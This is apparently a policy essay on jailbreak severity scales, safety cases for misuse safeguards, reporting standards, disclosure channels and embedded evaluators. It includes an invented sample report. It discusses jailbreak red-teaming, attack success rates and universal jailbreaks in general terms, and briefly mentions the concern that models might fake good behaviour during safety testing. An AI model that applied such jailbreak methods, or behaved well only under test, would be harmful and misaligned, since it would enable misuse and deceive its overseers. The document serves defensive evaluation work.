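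Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding the scores makes some sense. If every extra point on any axis tripled the expected harm, two extra points would mean nine times the harm. Adding points would then amount to multiplying the underlying factors, which is also how expected harm works. But nobody has shown that a point of discoverability raises expected harm as much as a point of capability gain. Suppose each axis ran from 0 to 4. A secret technique that gives expert-level help against one target might score 4, 0, 2 and 0, and a public one that gives slight help with several tasks might score 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6, but a bank defending itself would want to treat them very differently.

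Anthropic partly addresses this by treating the calculated level as a minimum. Assessors may never lower it, but they may raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because no fix is expected soon. This stops a developer from explaining away a high score, but not from choosing low scores for the axes in the first place.

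### A baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Jailbreaking a model to find the same flaw today gives the attacker no capability gain, because every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak is CJS-0.

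Measuring severity this way is right in principle, because uplift matters most. But each score then needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison. A regulator who compares a CJS-3 from 2026 with a CJS-1 from 2027 can't tell from the scores alone whether the second jailbreak was milder or other models had become as capable.

Assessors must also decide what belongs in the baseline. Anthropic's draft refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources". Grok 4.5 is publicly deployed, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for it in cybersecurity at $24 each. If a jailbroken Grok counts, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives the same help is CJS-0, and Anthropic's score improves because a competitor's safeguards are poor. If Grok counts only with its safeguards intact, the Fable 5 jailbreak might be CJS-2 or CJS-3, even though a real attacker could simply jailbreak Grok. Including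 the jailbroken Grok seems better for judging the danger to the public, while excluding it seems better for judging a developer's safeguards.

Open-weight models raise the baseline too. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, sent models 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44% of them, while every closed frontier model did so on less than 16%. Attackers can therefore already use the open-weight model to get much of what the closed models refuse, if its answers are as good.

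0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite approach to other models. It rates a technique as more severe the more models it works on, because more products need fixing. A jailbreak that gets the same help from ten models would score high on this scale, but it might score low on the CJS scale because it gives an attacker almost nothing new. 0DIN's measure is probably more useful to a team that has to warn ten developers than to a government deciding whether to withdraw one model.

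The rating of the jailbreak in Amazon's report about Fable 5 depends almost entirely on capability gain. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do everything the report described, which would make the jailbreak CJS-0. An official who believed that the technique would reveal more on harder code would score it above zero on capability gain, and the other three axes would then also count. Both sides could have used the scale to see exactly where they disagreed, but not to determine who was right.

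### What CVSS got wrong

Anthropic modeled its CJS scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Vendors, security teams and regulators have used CVSS for nearly two decades. Sophos, a security company, separates criticisms of the CVSS concept from criticisms of how organizations use it, and the CJS scale could have both kinds of problem too.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that a CVSS base score measures severity without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. It cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and moved to a decision method that accounts for more of the circumstances.

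The CJS scale covers some of what CVSS base scores leave out, since ease of weaponization and discoverability both affect how likely an attack is. However, its ratings of both are predictions. Security teams can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which draws on data about real attacks to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it lets organizations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based approach takes. Developers could similarly use their own logs to estimate how often people use each jailbreak. They would need to know this because, if each CJS level were five times as serious as the one below, 25 uses of a CJS-1 jailbreak would do as much harm as one use of a CJS-3 jailbreak.

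The scale also leaves out how the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a different risk in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to production systems. The company with the email agent would have to factor in its own deployment, and Resilient Cyber expects that most organizations won't do this, as happened with CVSS. The scale doesn't help much with choosing a product either, because it rates reported jailbreaks, and a product that nobody has examined has no bad scores.

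Discoverability also has a practical problem, because a jailbreak scores low if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but that reporter needs somewhere to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies what they have found. Anthropic has opened a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

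It also matters who does the scoring. Gleave says that FAR.AI reported what it considered severe universal jailbreaks to one developer, which replied that fixing them was not on its roadmap, while another developer treated the same kind of output as a top priority. This is a good argument for a common scale, but also a reason to be wary of letting each developer apply it to its own products. The blog Resilient Cyber prefers that an independent body run the scale and suggests the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which has a broader scoring system for AI flaws at version 0.8. The blog's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the recommendation.

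So far, the industry has developed these scales itself. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which overlap heavily with Anthropic's axes. Anthropic called its own version an early draft, and no developer or government appears to have committed to either scale.

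The drafters could first check whether different people give the same jailbreak the same score. FAR.AI did this for its judge by having two people independently label the same 120 answers, and their agreement was high (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Anthropic and its partners could have their own staff, government testers and outside researchers each score the same 50 past jailbreaks, then publish how much the scores differed. If developers consistently rated their own jailbreaks one level lower than outsiders did, a regulator would know not to rely on a developer's own score.

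## What should a report on safeguards contain?

A regulator who can't rely on a developer's own severity scores needs the evidence behind them, arranged so that others can check each step. A safety case is supposed to provide this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which ties a safety case to "a given application in a given environment", so a case for a chatbot doesn't cover an agent built on the same model.

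DeepMind's researchers distinguish two ways to argue that the risk of misuse is low. The developer can show that the model cannot give dangerous help, in which case jailbreaks hardly matter. If the model can give such help, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep the help from people who would misuse it. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so it could make only the second argument there.

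### From a claim to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the second kind of argument for an imaginary developer. Three of the six researchers work at UK AISI, and their example follows the five steps in the institute's February 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. The developer states which threat the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, evaluates them in two steps, and assembles the evidence into an argument.

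The main claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, $T$. Three narrower claims support it: that only one route to large-scale harm matters, that the safeguards and the developer's response to new jailbreaks keep the risk on that route below $T$, and that the safeguards stay in place.

The threat model in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers what this person would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order, and each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with an unguarded model's. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests were answered after a given number of hours. Account bans would keep interrupting the work, so the developer doesn't enforce them. It tells testers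 when they would have lost an account and adds to their hours the time a separate team needed to get around a ban.

The next step converts hours into harm. The harm that the assistant adds in a year is

$$U=aD\left[\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt-\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt\right]$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts in a year, $D$ is the damage from one that succeeds, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The chance that an attempt lasting a time $t$ succeeds is $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ with the guarded assistant and $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ with no assistant. Red-team results enter through a second equation:

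$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Without safeguards, an attacker who can use $Q$ answers a day needs $r/Q$ days to work through $r$ answers from the assistant, and then succeeds with probability $p_{\text{pre}}$. Safeguards don't change that probability, but they delay the attempt by $E(r)$, the time it takes to get $r$ answers past them.

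Suppose a project needs 60 answers at three a day, ten people attempt it each year, and those who finish have a 5% chance of success. These and the other numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 10% | 0.05 |

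The guarded assistant adds 0.03 successes a year. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the expected added damage would be $30 million a year, and the developer could release the model only if $T$ were higher than that.

The attack success rate affects this argument only through $E(r)$. If each try takes ten minutes and succeeds 2.5% of the time, an answer takes 40 tries on average, and 60 answers take 400 hours. At ten hours a day, that is the 40 days of delay in the last row. Halving the rate would double the delay, bring the total to 100 days and remove the assistant's contribution. But if somebody can find a universal jailbreak in seven hours, then even if the 2.5% is accurate, the delay is less than a day and the expected successes go back up to about 0.25.

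After release, many more people start looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working for as long as the model is available, with permission to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold $T$, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to complete an attempt.

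### Assumptions and objections

Most of the argument depends on things that no jailbreak test measures. The requests have to represent what attackers would ask, the red-teamers have to be better than novices, and the experts have to be roughly right about how many people would try and how soon they would give up. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the assumptions in their risk model are false, but think developers can choose values that err on the side of caution. They also assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Part of their evidence was that models in early 2025 couldn't yet fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety testing, and a developer would need new evidence now.

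The result looks more exact than it is. If 20% of attackers in the example, rather than 10%, would persist for 60 days, the assistant would add 0.08 successes a year instead of 0.03, and nobody has data that could show which percentage is closer to the truth. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. Cautious inputs can also inflate the estimate. An expert who doubles each of four multiplied inputs to be safe gets a risk estimate 16 times as high, and the researchers worry about evaluations that raise false alarms.

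The method is also expensive. Ten specialists working full time at $200 an hour would cost about $4 million a year, not counting bounties, threat modeling or the separate test of account bans. A frontier developer can afford that, but a small company probably can't. The paper describes simpler variants, which mostly produce higher risk estimates.

A more basic objection is that the developer argues its own case. It selects the experts, the route to harm and $T$, and the example cites expert judgment as evidence in seven places. Clymer and colleagues try to protect the red team from this conflict of interest by recommending that its members hold no equity in the company and earn large sums for getting past the safeguards. They propose no similar protection for the experts who estimate the number of attackers.

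The approach also works badly for fast attacks. A month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause great harm within days, and the researchers leave that problem open. This gap is serious for cybersecurity, where an attacker needs no laboratory and may be able to act the same day.

Even supporters of safety cases don't think AI developers can write rigorous ones yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover risks during training, not misuse by customers.

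Still, a claim tree has one advantage over a system card in that outsiders can challenge a particular branch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators routinely try to verify or falsify each of a developer's safety claims and publish the results.

### Existing reporting standards

Few deployers would read a whole safety case, so they need a short report that covers the same items every time. The most detailed template for one comes from tests of dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under this checklist, a developer should report the number of test items, the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how an automated grader compares with human graders, and how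 uncertain the scores are. The developer should also state what result would have refuted its conclusion and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

Much of this would improve jailbreak reports as well. For the fixed jailbreak prompts in the Astra card, OpenAI gave confidence intervals and disclosed that production safeguards were off, but it didn't describe the judge. Checking the card against STREAM would have revealed that omission. But STREAM has no items for an attack budget, false refusals or the time to fix a jailbreak, because a knowledge benchmark doesn't involve an attacker.

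Maple and colleagues fill part of that gap by asking for the success rate of every attack configuration. They point out that this adds little work, since anyone who reports the best configuration has already run the others.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work. It was in use by late 2026, when the nonprofit Transluce committed to it for an assessment at OpenAI. There is less evidence that developers have adopted STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports with the STREAM checklist, but all three came out before STREAM did.

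### A one-page report

Suppose a developer sells a model called Larkspur 2 and has to report on its safeguards against biological misuse. Testers use an automated attack that rewrites a request each time it fails, and they make 100 tries per request even if an earlier try succeeds.

| Line | Entry for Larkspur 2, December 1, 2026 | Who needs it | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice with up to $30,000 who wants to make a known biological weapon | Regulator, deployer | The detailed route to harm |
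| Version and safeguards | Version 2.1 with refusal training and two classifiers; account bans off | Regulator, deployer | Classifier settings |
| Attack budget | 500 requests, 100 tries each | Regulator, deployer | Requests and attack prompts |
| Success within 1 try | 6 of 500, or 1.2% (0.6–2.6%) | Regulator, deployer | Nothing |
| Success within 10 tries | 31 of 500, or 6.2% (4.4–8.7%) | Regulator, deployer | Nothing |
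| Success within 100 tries | 90 of 500, or 18% (15–22%) | Regulator, deployer | Nothing |
| Expert search | Five experts, 40 hours each; two found universal jailbreaks, after 11 and 26 hours | Regulator, deployer | The jailbreaks |
| Judge error | People confirmed every success counted above and found no missed ones in 1,000 random answers that the judge had cleared | Regulator | The answers |
| False refusals | 12 of 2,000 harmless biology questions, or 0.6% (0.3–1.0%) | Deployer, regulator | Nothing |
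| Time to fix | Median 6 days, longest 34, for the last 12 reported jailbreaks | Regulator, deployer | Details of any still unfixed |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027, or the next change to the model or safeguards | Regulator, deployer | Nothing |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which don't account for mistakes by the judge, and those could matter far more. A sample of 1,000 answers that the judge cleared contained no successes, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all cleared answers could still be successes. The judge cleared about 49,000 answers, so it could have missed around 150 successes. If each was on a different request with no other successes, the success rate within 100 tries would be 48% instead of 18%. That is a worst case, because missed successes probably cluster on the requests that were already easy to break. But a regulator might reasonably ask for a larger sample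 before relying on the 18%.

A deployer can mostly leave it to the regulator to check the judge that scored the attacks, and can start with the false refusal rate. At a rate of 0.6%, a biology department that sends 10,000 harmless questions a month should expect about 60 refusals. The department also needs to know that account bans were turned off during the test, because a real attacker might lose several accounts before the hundredth try.

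The expert search and the time to fix are the lines that matter most for the safety case. Eleven hours is a far shorter delay than the 40 days in the earlier example, so the developer has to argue either that novices won't get hold of such a jailbreak or that it will block the jailbreak quickly. The longest fix took 34 days, so if the safety case promised a correction within a month, the developer has already missed that deadline once.

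The expiry date forces the developer to repeat the test. Even four months may be too long, given how quickly OpenAI has replaced its own tests.

The public version must omit some details because they would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including its statement in the report. For Larkspur 2, UK AISI could confirm that it had read the requests and the unfixed jailbreaks and that the public summary was fair. Withholding the success rates themselves is much harder to justify, because knowing them would help an attacker very little in deciding what to type.

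### Outside researchers

The report's line on fixing times is only as useful as the channel for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting them. Both companies' bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed without its consent. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

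Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit without such an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. It doesn't pay for submissions. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programs they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

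Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish how long fixes take for each model. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI flaws into the center's process, but developers don't have to respond. With a clearinghouse, the developer of Larkspur 2 couldn't shorten its median fixing time by ignoring the emails it found hardest to deal with.

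### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside researchers can find a jailbreak but can't see the developer's records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and access to internal tools.

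OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week visit starting in early December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing.

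| Assessor | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor can disclose about that |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable; staff conversations that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
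| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and how the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

A right to complain about redactions has some value, but it doesn't replace the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the speed of research rather than misuse, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR disclosed this at the top of the report. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the table. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland,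 refused to supply the missing material but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Some critics doubt that these teams can act as a check at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and by its own account employs people with strong social ties to staff at AI companies. The point about authority is hard to dispute while the arrangement is voluntary. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that access under OpenAI's pilot appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised, and Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

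The Larkspur report's bigger limitation is its subject. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so none of them checks OpenAI's published jailbreak rates. Among Anthropic's evaluators, SecureBio probably has the most relevant experience, because it has tested biological safeguards with and without classifiers. But Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives SecureBio or its other evaluators.
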